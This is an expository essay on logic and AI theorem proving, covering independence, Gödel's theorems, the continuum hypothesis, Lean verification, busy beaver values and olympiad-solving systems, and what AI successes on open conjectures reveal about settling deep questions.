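# What AI successes on open mathematical problems show about settling deep questions

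## Provable, independent and undecidable questions

Mathematicians settle most questions by proof, reasoning step by step from a short list of accepted assumptions called axioms. Since 2023 AI systems have become very good at this, progressing from competition problems for secondary-school students to conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations. In November 2026 these came to include the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. For some questions, though, neither answer follows from the axioms. The best known is the continuum hypothesis (CH), the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Whether AI's success with open conjectures is evidence about questions like CH depends on a few ideas from logic, most of them nearly a century old.

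### Axioms and proofs

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of formal proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". The last statement on the list is the theorem. Checking such a list takes patience but no insight, so a machine can do it.

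For this to work, there must also be a mechanical way to recognise an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* includes this condition in its definition of a formal system. The list of axioms may still be infinite. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, has a separate axiom of induction for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A simple program can check whether a given sentence is one of these infinitely many axioms.

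The usual axioms for mathematics are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC. The axiom of choice permits choosing one member from each of infinitely many sets at once, and without it the axioms are called ZF. The axioms of ZFC describe only sets, but mathematicians can build numbers, functions and spaces out of sets, and almost everything they prove follows from ZFC in principle. In practice, hardly anybody writes out the derivation, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with its proofs in Hilbert's format.

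A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. A statement is independent of a list of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. If the accepted axioms prove or refute a statement, they settle it, even if no one has found the proof.

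### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, which Poonen (2012) distinguishes in *Undecidable problems*. A single statement is undecidable if it is independent of some axioms, as CH is of ZFC. An infinite family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. Poonen's example is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. No computer program can do this correctly for all such equations.

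Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable in the algorithmic sense. If a single yes-or-no question has an answer, then either a program that prints YES and stops or one that prints NO and stops gives that answer, even if nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, points out that the same is true of any finite number of questions, because ν questions have 2^ν possible sets of answers, and for each set there is a program that prints it.

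The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in all cases. If one did, we could number all the programs and use the algorithm to write a program H that stops on input x exactly when program number x does not stop on input x. H would then stop on its own number if and only if it did not stop on that number, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm can exist.

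The two meanings are connected. Suppose that ZFC proved or refuted every statement of the form "this program stops on this input", and always correctly. Then a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the theorems of ZFC until either the statement or its negation appeared. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, so ZFC must leave at least one such statement open. In fact it must leave infinitely many open, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could write the answers to those into the code by hand.

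People often use these terms more loosely, calling a single conjecture "decidable" when they mean that the axioms settle it. This can lead to bad inferences. The theorem about Hilbert's tenth problem implies nothing about whether a particular equation is hard, and an AI system that solved even a thousand notorious equations would not weaken the theorem.

### Gödel's theorems and the continuum hypothesis

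Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. The strengthened theorem is that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some statement in its language is independent of it. Gödel's second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

A theory without enough arithmetic can be complete. Examples are the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations. When the theorem does apply to a system, there is a statement the system can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as a new axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the enlarged system is still a formal system with enough arithmetic and so has another such statement.

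Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, correctly tells a popular audience that for any list of axioms there will always be true statements that do not follow from them. Unprovability is always relative to a system. If system F does not prove statement A, then the system made of F plus A proves it in one line. The theorems therefore do not show that some truths are beyond all proof, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a common misunderstanding. It is harder to establish whether anyone has good reason to accept A as an axiom. A statement that no justified axioms would ever settle would be absolutely undecidable, and Gödel's theorems do not show that there are any.

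Gödel's method constructs an independent sentence for each system, but one that nobody had wondered about beforehand. The continuum hypothesis (CH), by contrast, was a question mathematicians already wanted to answer. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, counted two sets as equal in size if their members can be paired off one to one. In 1874 he showed that the whole numbers and the real numbers can't be paired this way, so there are at least two sizes of infinity. He spent years trying to prove CH, which says that no size lies between these two. Hilbert put the problem first on his list for the twentieth century.

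According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, Gödel proved in 1938 that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when CH is added, so ZFC cannot refute CH. Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that if ZFC is consistent, it also remains consistent when the negation of CH is added, so ZFC cannot prove CH. In *Who Proved the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis?*, Callard and Yourgrau (2026) find it strange that Cohen routinely gets the credit for independence when everyone agrees that he proved one half of it.

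Gödel and Cohen both worked with models of ZFC, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. Whatever the axioms prove must hold in every model. Gödel started with a model and found a smaller one inside it, containing only the sets that a certain step-by-step construction produces, in which CH is true. Cohen instead enlarged a model by adding new sets, including enough new real numbers to make CH false. His method is called forcing. In *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, Aaronson calls Cohen's half the harder one and describes how quickly forcing came to dominate set theory as a tool for showing that the axioms can't settle a question.

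Both theorems assume that ZFC is consistent, and the second incompleteness theorem explains why they cannot be proved in ZFC without that assumption. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that CH is unprovable in ZFC is also a proof that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof can be carried out in ZFC.

### The form of the question

The independence of CH might suggest that any stubborn conjecture could also be independent, but how much independence would reveal depends on the conjecture's logical form.

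Some statements about all whole numbers can, if false, be refuted by a single counterexample that anyone can check with a finite calculation. Logicians call these Π⁰₁ statements. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, since four whole numbers would be enough to refute it. The Riemann hypothesis can also be put in this form, but proving that takes some work.

In its usual form the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ... for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and which mathematicians extend to the rest of the complex plane apart from s = 1. According to the hypothesis, every nonreal number at which the function equals zero has real part exactly 1/2. There are no whole numbers to test here. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

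σ(n) ≤ H_n + exp(H_n)·log(H_n),

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, and log is the natural logarithm.

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H₁₂ is about 3.1032, its exponential is about 22.2693 and its logarithm is about 1.1324, so the bound is 3.1032 + 22.2693 × 1.1324, or about 28.32, and the inequality barely holds. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) works out the divisor sum for n = 10 as its example. That sum is 18, well below the bound of about 23.03. The number 12 is a close case because it is one of the colossally abundant numbers (2, 6, 12, 60, 120, ...), a sparse set of numbers with exceptionally large divisor sums for their size. Lagarias notes that if the inequality failed anywhere, it would fail for at least one number in this set, and that any failure would have to be at a very large n.

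The proof builds on Guy Robin's earlier work comparing σ(n) with e^γ·n·log log n, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Robin showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, σ(n) never exceeds this bound for n ≥ 5041. Lagarias's bound is larger than Robin's because H_n is always larger than log n + γ, so his inequality also holds for n ≥ 5041, and a computer check covers the numbers up to 5040. For the other direction, Robin showed that if the hypothesis is false, σ(n) exceeds his bound by at least C·n·log log n/(log n)^β for infinitely many n, for some positive C and some β below 1/2. Lagarias's bound exceeds Robin's by at most 7n/log n for n ≥ 20. For large n, this is less than the amount by which σ(n) exceeds Robin's bound, so σ(n) also exceeds Lagarias's bound for some n.

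If the inequality failed at some n, a computer could confirm it by calculating the right-hand side to enough decimal places. A single counterexample would therefore refute the Riemann hypothesis. There are other routes to this conclusion besides Lagarias's, and *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (Nayebi, 2012) surveys several.

Other arithmetical statements, those about only whole numbers, their sums and their products, do not obviously have this form. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13. (*A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports a dispute about OpenAI that involves this conjecture.) If the conjecture were false, there would be a last pair, but examining that pair would not show that it was the last. That would require knowing that no larger pair exists,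 which is again a claim about infinitely many numbers. Such statements may still have equivalents that a single example could refute, since the Riemann hypothesis did not look refutable by example either until somebody found the right equivalent. Nayebi has tried to find one for the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which concerns how evenly primes spread across arithmetic progressions.

CH is further away still, because it is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, which need not be defined by any rule. The difficulty comes from sets without a simple enough description, since the question has a known answer for the rest. For example, the Cantor–Bendixson theorem shows that every infinite closed set of reals (one that contains all its limit points) is the same size as either the whole numbers or the reals.

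### What independence would reveal

If the Riemann hypothesis were shown to be independent of ZFC, it would have to be true. If it were false, Lagarias's inequality would fail at some particular n. Checking that n takes a finite calculation, and ZFC can prove the result of any finite calculation, so ZFC would refute the hypothesis. That would contradict independence, since ZFC does not refute an independent statement. The same argument applies to every statement that is refutable by example.

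Poonen applies the argument to a polynomial. Assume that ZFC is consistent and sound about whole numbers, meaning that it proves only true things about them. Then one could in principle write down a specific polynomial for which ZFC neither proves nor refutes that it equals zero for some integers. The polynomial has no integer zeros, because if it had one, substituting those integers and calculating the result would prove that it did. Within ZFC, this reasoning proves only that if ZFC is consistent and sound about whole numbers, then the polynomial has no integer zeros. ZFC cannot prove the "if" part, by the second incompleteness theorem, so the reasoning does not give a ZFC proof that the polynomial has no integer zeros.

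So statements of this form can be true even if ZFC cannot prove them. The consistency of ZFC is one such statement, since deriving a single contradiction would refute it. But a proof that such a statement is independent would also show that it is true.

The argument that independence implies truth does not work for the twin prime conjecture, because if the conjecture were false, there would not necessarily be a refutation in ZFC. The argument fails more thoroughly for CH. A counterexample would be an infinite set of reals, and confirming it would require ruling out every possible pairing with the whole numbers and every possible pairing with the reals, which no finite calculation can do. Independence also cannot imply that CH is true, because the negation of CH is equally independent and would then have to be true as well.

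Forcing, the method that showed CH independent, cannot do the same for the Riemann hypothesis or the twin prime conjecture, because both can be expressed as arithmetical statements. Cohen's enlargement of a model adds new sets of whole numbers but no new whole numbers, so an arithmetical statement is true in the enlarged model exactly when it is true in the original.

### What Lean checks

Almost nobody used to write Hilbert's kind of proof, but it is now common because AI systems write it. They mostly use Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib. A program in Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

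Kernels are software and have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding these bugs. Lean, which de Moura created, now comes with four additional kernels so that users can check a proof with several of them. Anthropic's Claude, under close human supervision, wrote a consistency proof for one of the additional kernels, con-leche. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and an assumption of this kind is expected given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

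A mistake in the reasoning is therefore unlikely to survive. The remaining risk is that the proof is valid but proves the wrong statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind. A post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives the example of a Lean statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

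A competent reader catches that one in seconds, but others are harder to catch. The same post discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

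The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case in this respect, since experts had vetted its statement in Mathlib. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of 17 million lines of code was exactly that statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because anyone can prove the hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom.

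### Three senses of settling a question

By settling a question, most mathematicians usually mean proving or refuting it from the accepted axioms. A proof or refutation of the Riemann hypothesis would settle it in this sense.

Settling a question can also mean proving that the accepted axioms leave it open, as Gödel and Cohen did for the continuum hypothesis (CH). This result is an ordinary theorem. CH is about arbitrary sets of reals, but the claim that ZFC does not prove CH is about finite lists of symbols, and a single ZFC proof of CH would refute it. It is disputed whether such a theorem settles the original question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those who think it does pluralists, and counts Cohen among them. Pluralists hold that one may adopt either CH or its negation, and that there is no fact about which is correct. Gödel thought that independence showed only how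 little the current axioms capture.

For anyone who agrees with Gödel, settling the question also requires justifying a new axiom that answers it. Finding such an axiom is trivial, since either CH itself or its negation would do. All the difficulty is in finding reasons to accept one. Lean would accept a correct proof from either axiom, but it cannot check those reasons.

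## What logic implies for any machine that proves theorems

Some limits on what AI can prove were known long before AI existed, because they apply to every computer program, however intelligent. They apply even to the simplest open-ended statements in mathematics, those that a single counterexample would refute.

### Why a truthful machine misses some truths

Suppose a machine prints mathematical statements and never prints a false one. It could be a neural network that searches for proofs, or a thousand such networks checking each other's work. The only other assumption is that the machine runs a program, so anyone with the program could run it and list its output.

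Suppose this list eventually contained every true statement that is refutable by example. It would then contain every true statement of the form "program p never stops", since p stopping would refute such a statement. We could then solve the halting problem, much as we could with a complete list of ZFC's theorems, by running p alongside the machine until either p stopped or the machine printed "p never stops". No program can do this for every p, so the list must leave out at least one true statement.

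We can write down a specific true statement that the machine never prints. Let D be a program that runs the machine and stops as soon as the machine prints "D never stops". (Programs can refer to their own code, by a trick similar to the one in Gödel's proof.) If the machine printed this statement, D would stop and the statement would be false. Since the machine never prints anything false, it never prints this statement. D therefore never stops, so the statement is true.

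Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) state the same limit in terms of axioms in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. If a program can list the axioms of a consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, that extension does not prove every true statement of this kind. Assuming consistency is enough here, because a system that proved a false statement refutable by example would also prove the result of the calculation that refutes it, and so would contradict itself.

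Randomness doesn't remove these limits. If a machine flips coins and never prints a falsehood however they land, a program without randomness can work through all the possible flips and list everything the machine might print. A system that retrains itself is also a single program, unless it learns from people or experiments, because then its output depends on more than its code.

Allowing errors makes more difference. A program could print "p never stops" for every program p, and withdraw the statement if p stopped. Its final answer would always be right. But nobody could tell from its output whether a statement that still stood would later be withdrawn, so the program would be of little use for settling questions.

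Like unprovability, this limit is relative: D depends on the machine, and a second machine could print "D never stops" without difficulty.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from incompleteness that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes him. Diophantine problems are about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations.

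The argument is roughly this. Either some program can list all the arithmetical statements that people could ever prove, given unlimited time and no mistakes, or no program can. If no program can, then the mind can do something that no machine can. If some program can, then by the argument above its list omits a true statement of the kind that is refutable by example. People could never prove this statement, and they could never refute it because it is true, so it would be absolutely undecidable. Both halves of Gödel's "or" could be correct.

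It is tempting to think that AI's recent successes favour the second half, but I doubt they tell us much either way.

An AI system that reproduced every theorem humans have ever proved would not settle whether the mind is a machine, because those theorems form a finite list, and every finite list can be printed by some program. The disjunction is about what people could prove in principle. If an AI system could prove all of that without ever printing a falsehood, the second half of the disjunction would follow, and some truths would be beyond both the system and us. But no finite track record could show that a system met this condition.

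### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses any machine, but he did not claim to have proved it. The philosopher John Lucas published what he said was a proof in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in two books, the first in 1989.

Suppose Lucas's mathematical ability were exactly that of some machine M. Lucas could construct the program D for M and see that D never stops. M can never print this, so Lucas can do something M can't, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

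The standard reply is that Lucas has shown only that if M prints no falsehoods, then D never stops. M can prove this too if it includes enough arithmetic. To conclude that D never stops, Lucas would have to know that M makes no errors. People have good reasons to believe this about a simple system like Peano arithmetic, but M is supposed to be a complete description of Lucas's own mathematical ability, and mathematicians make mistakes. If Lucas is a consistent machine, then by the second incompleteness theorem he cannot prove his own consistency.

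*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that Penrose's argument relies on a recipe for turning a machine's description into a sentence. The recipe is itself an algorithm, so it is hard to see how following it could show that people do something no algorithm can. As the paper admits, this shows that the argument contains an error but doesn't locate it. The paper also reports that the philosopher Peter Koellner thinks the argument probably fails even if one grants that the system proves only truths. Turing's own solution, according to the paper, was to stop expecting an intelligent machine to be consistent.

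If Lucas and Penrose were right, people would have a permanent advantage over AI in mathematics, at least in principle. Without their argument, there is no proof of any such advantage.

### Adding axioms again and again

If a system cannot prove its own consistency, we can add its consistency as a new axiom, then do the same for the enlarged system. Turing studied this idea in 1939. We can start with Peano arithmetic and add, for every arithmetical statement A, the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A". Taking A to be "0 = 1" gives the consistency of Peano arithmetic, so the new system is stronger than the old one. We can repeat this infinitely many times, then pool all the axioms so far and continue from there. Logicians number the stages 0, 1, 2, ..., then ω for the first stage after all the finite ones, then ω + 1, and so on.

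Turing proved that every true statement of the kind that a counterexample could refute becomes provable by stage ω + 1, given a suitable description of the stages. This is compatible with the limit on truthful machines because the result depends on how the stages are described. A simplified version with only one new axiom shows why.

Suppose we list the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one. Before writing the nth axiom, we test Lagarias's inequality from the previous section at n, and if it fails, we add "0 = 1" to the list. If the inequality always holds, the list contains exactly the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Now suppose we add an axiom stating that the original list is consistent. It follows immediately that the inequality always holds, since a failure would have put "0 = 1" on the list. The Riemann hypothesis then follows by Lagarias's theorem.

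The new axiom is about the list, and nobody can be sure that the list is only Peano arithmetic until someone proves the Riemann hypothesis. So this only looks like a proof of the hypothesis from the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which hardly anyone doubts. All the difficulty of the problem is now in choosing the axiom. Pakhomov and colleagues explain that Turing's and Solomon Feferman's proofs both use descriptions of this kind, which one can recognise as describing a natural system only if one already knows that the statement in question is true.

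Turing conjectured that his method would reach every arithmetical truth. Feferman refuted this in 1962, but he also proved that slightly stronger axioms, of the form "for every number x, if the system proves A(x), then A(x)", are enough. Pakhomov and colleagues worked out how many stages are needed. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is true, a suitable sequence of stages of length ω + 1 proves it.

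No sequence of extensions that a program can follow will prove every arithmetical truth, because the program could then list those truths, which no program can do. Feferman found longer sequences that do prove them all. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a sequence is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves, and Feferman stressed that this limits the significance of his results for what we can know.

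An AI system could extend its own axioms in this way. But if a program chooses the extensions, the system and all its future extensions amount to one program, and the original limit applies to that program.

### Why forcing leaves arithmetic alone

Adding axioms of this kind deals with the independence that Gödel discovered. The independence of CH comes instead from forcing, which cannot change the truth of an arithmetical statement because it adds no new whole numbers to a model.

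Joseph Shoenfield's absoluteness theorem extends this to statements of the form "there is a set X of whole numbers such that, for every set Y of whole numbers, ...", where the rest is arithmetical. Such a statement has the same truth value in a model, in the model's forcing enlargements, and in the smaller inner model that Gödel used for CH. Forcing can change the truth of the slightly more complicated statement that some set of whole numbers lies outside Gödel's inner model. CH is more complicated still, because it is about sets of real numbers.

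An answer to CH would therefore not yield any new theorems of arithmetic. Suppose somebody proved the twin prime conjecture from ZFC and CH together. Every model of ZFC contains Gödel's inner model, where CH is true, so the conjecture would be true there. The inner model has the same whole numbers as the full model, so the conjecture would be true in the full model as well. Any statement that is true in every model of ZFC has a proof in ZFC, so the conjecture could be proved without CH. If the proof used the negation of CH instead, the same argument would work with Cohen's enlarged models.

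No arithmetical theorem that an AI system proves can support CH by being a consequence of CH that ZFC alone does not imply. The same is true of the negation of CH.

Arithmetical statements can still be independent of ZFC by Gödel's incompleteness theorems. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it has models in which the statement "ZFC is consistent" is false. These models contain extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and one of these extra numbers encodes a supposed proof of a contradiction. Forcing cannot turn an ordinary model into one of these.

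### The busy beaver function

The busy beaver function gives a way to measure how soon Gödel's kind of independence begins. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962. It uses Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a small table of rules. A machine's size is its number of states, which are the rows of the table. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine with two symbols can take before stopping when it starts on a blank tape, counting only machines that eventually stop.

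Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether a given n-state machine ever stops by running it for BB(n) steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program can exist. Each individual value is just a whole number, though, and a single n-state machine that stopped after more than k steps would disprove the claim that BB(n) is at most k.

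The obvious method is to simulate all the machines of a given size and discard those that show signs of never stopping, such as a repeating loop (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for the fourth seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the fourth value in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

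In 2024 an online collaboration proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that runs for this many steps before stopping, so it remained to show that no five-state machine that stops runs longer. The proof uses Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and covers 181,385,789 machines. Algorithms called deciders handle nearly all of them. To show that a machine never stops, a typical decider finds a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and in which it never stops.

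Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One, Skelet #1, falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation, and they did not use AI code completion for the Coq proof. Stérin (2026) later reported, in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Coq proof of BB(4).

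The sixth value is much harder. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which still listed the problem as unsolved in late November 2026, BB(6) is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, which is more steps than anyone can simulate. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of powers with eight 10s, and the full expression is a tower of 10s whose height is another tower of 10s, whose height is 10↑↑8.

The other obstacle is machines that seem to run forever, but for which proving this looks very difficult. The best known is Antihydra, which is based on a sequence that starts at 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. Antihydra stops if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, this will almost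 certainly never happen, and Blanchard and colleagues estimate its probability at below 10⁻²²⁴'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They expected a proof to be very hard because the problem resembles the notorious Collatz conjecture. They also followed tradition in predicting that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

AI has helped decide the less difficult machines. Blanchard and colleagues had about 1,214 of roughly 33 billion six-state machines left to decide. By 30 September 2026 the number was down to 797, and BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), attributed much of September's progress to the increasing use of AI solvers.

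Larger machines can encode more familiar problems:

| States | A machine of this size stops if and only if... |
|---|---|
| 6 | Antihydra's sequence ever has more than twice as many odd terms as even ones |
| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false |
| 120 | the Riemann hypothesis is false |
| 215 | ZF is inconsistent |

Blanchard and colleagues describe the Goldbach machine. The newsletter reports the 120-state machine, which comes from a preprint by Joseph Shunia. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies that Shunia's machine never stops.

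The 215-state machine searches through all possible proofs in ZF and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215). If it could, it could also prove that the machine was still running after BB(215) steps, and hence that ZF is consistent. Adding the axiom of choice doesn't help, because, as BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes, ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run forever. This follows from the argument about inner models above.

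*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit machine of this kind. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. By August 2025, Andrew Wade had reached 432 states. In October 2026, a programmer known as Mira used ChatGPT to find a machine with 254 states, and Elliot Glazer, also using ChatGPT, got down to 230. Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215 on 21 October. People wrote formal verifications of all three machines with help from Claude.

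These records are upper bounds. ZFC can prove the value of BB(5) but not of BB(215) or any later term, so the first value it cannot prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Better programming narrows this range but doesn't change where ZFC first fails. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson asked whether BB(20) is already independent of set theory. After learning how large BB(6) is, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his guess. Antihydra may be extremely hard, but nobody has proved it independent of ZFC, a result that would lower the upper bound to 6.

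theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes an announcement of a smaller machine from November 2026. The machine has 192 states, was found with GPT-6 Astra, and stops if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent, so it can also prove that this machine never stops, which means the machine does not set a new record. The work did include some new mathematics. GPT-6 Astra came up with an argument that a variant of New Foundations can interpret the full theory, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into Lean code.

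Stronger axioms would settle whether the 215-state machine stops. Large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist, are one candidate. ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals can prove that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that the 215-state machine runs forever. But the enlarged system has the same limitation as ZFC. In February 2026 Matthew House constructed a 493-state machine that runs forever if the enlarged system is consistent, but in that case the system cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

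## Olympiad problems and program search

Even with the limits from computability theory, a machine could miss infinitely many truths and still prove every theorem that mathematicians care about. Finding out how much AI systems can prove in practice takes experiments, and the cleanest ones use tasks where success is easy to check. Either the answer is already known, or the system has to produce an object that anyone can check, such as a large set of points with some property.

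### Olympiad geometry

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual competition for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. The organisers have a solution to every problem before the competition starts.

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past olympiads. The best earlier program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist about 26. AlphaGeometry combines a conventional program with a language model. The program derives every fact it can from the given ones by fixed rules, such as that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Many geometry proofs also need a point or line that the problem does not mention, so when the rules produce nothing new, the language model adds one, such as the midpoint of a side.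 The program then derives whatever follows from the enlarged diagram, and the cycle repeats until the desired fact appears or time runs out.

There were too few human proofs to train the language model on, so DeepMind generated synthetic ones. It created random diagrams, derived facts about them using the rules, and traced each fact back to the points its derivation used. If a derivation used a point that wasn't needed to state the fact, that point served as an example of a useful point to add. The process produced about 100 million training examples.

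No problem in this kind of geometry is independent of the axioms. Coordinates turn a problem about a fixed number of points, lines and circles into a statement about real numbers, and Tarski's theory of the real numbers is complete. An algorithm that settles every such problem has therefore existed for decades, but it is usually far too slow to use, and AlphaGeometry's achievement was to find solutions faster.

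### How AlphaProof learns from Lean

For other subjects, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. At each point in an unfinished proof, Lean displays the remaining goal, and the next instruction, called a tactic, changes that goal.

Suppose the goal is to show that if a and b are even, then a + b is even. One tactic rewrites a as 2m and b as 2n, so the new goal is to find an integer k with 2m + 2n = 2k. If the next tactic sets k = m + n, simple algebra completes the proof. If it sets k = mn, the remaining equation is false in general, so no tactic can prove it and the search has to go back and try something else.

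In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests tactics and estimates how far each goal is from a finished proof, and a search program uses the estimates to choose which lines to explore. Whenever Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the same tactics in similar positions. The improved network can then prove harder statements, and those proofs become the next training data. DeepMind had used the same method for AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, with the result of each game in place of Lean's check.

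AlphaProof's training required a huge supply of formal statements to practise on. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, with many versions of each, which gave roughly 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a wrong translation is still a precise statement, and Lean can check any proposed proof of it. Many of the mistranslated statements were false, so AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and it could learn from success at either. It could have learned nothing from a statement independent of Lean's axioms, because Lean would never accept a proof of the statement or of its negation.

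At the 2024 olympiad AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely, and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the computation took two to three days. AlphaProof spent much of this time on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, training on the easier ones, with Lean checking its attempts, until it could solve the original.

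### From silver to full marks

The 2024 result was surpassed a year later, when Google and OpenAI each reported 35 points, for complete solutions to five of the six problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the IMO certified Google's result but not OpenAI's, and that about a tenth of the 630 human contestants won gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Other companies used Lean. According to *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of news and research, ByteDance's Seed Prover solved four problems completely and reached silver level, while the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had reached gold level with formally verified proofs.

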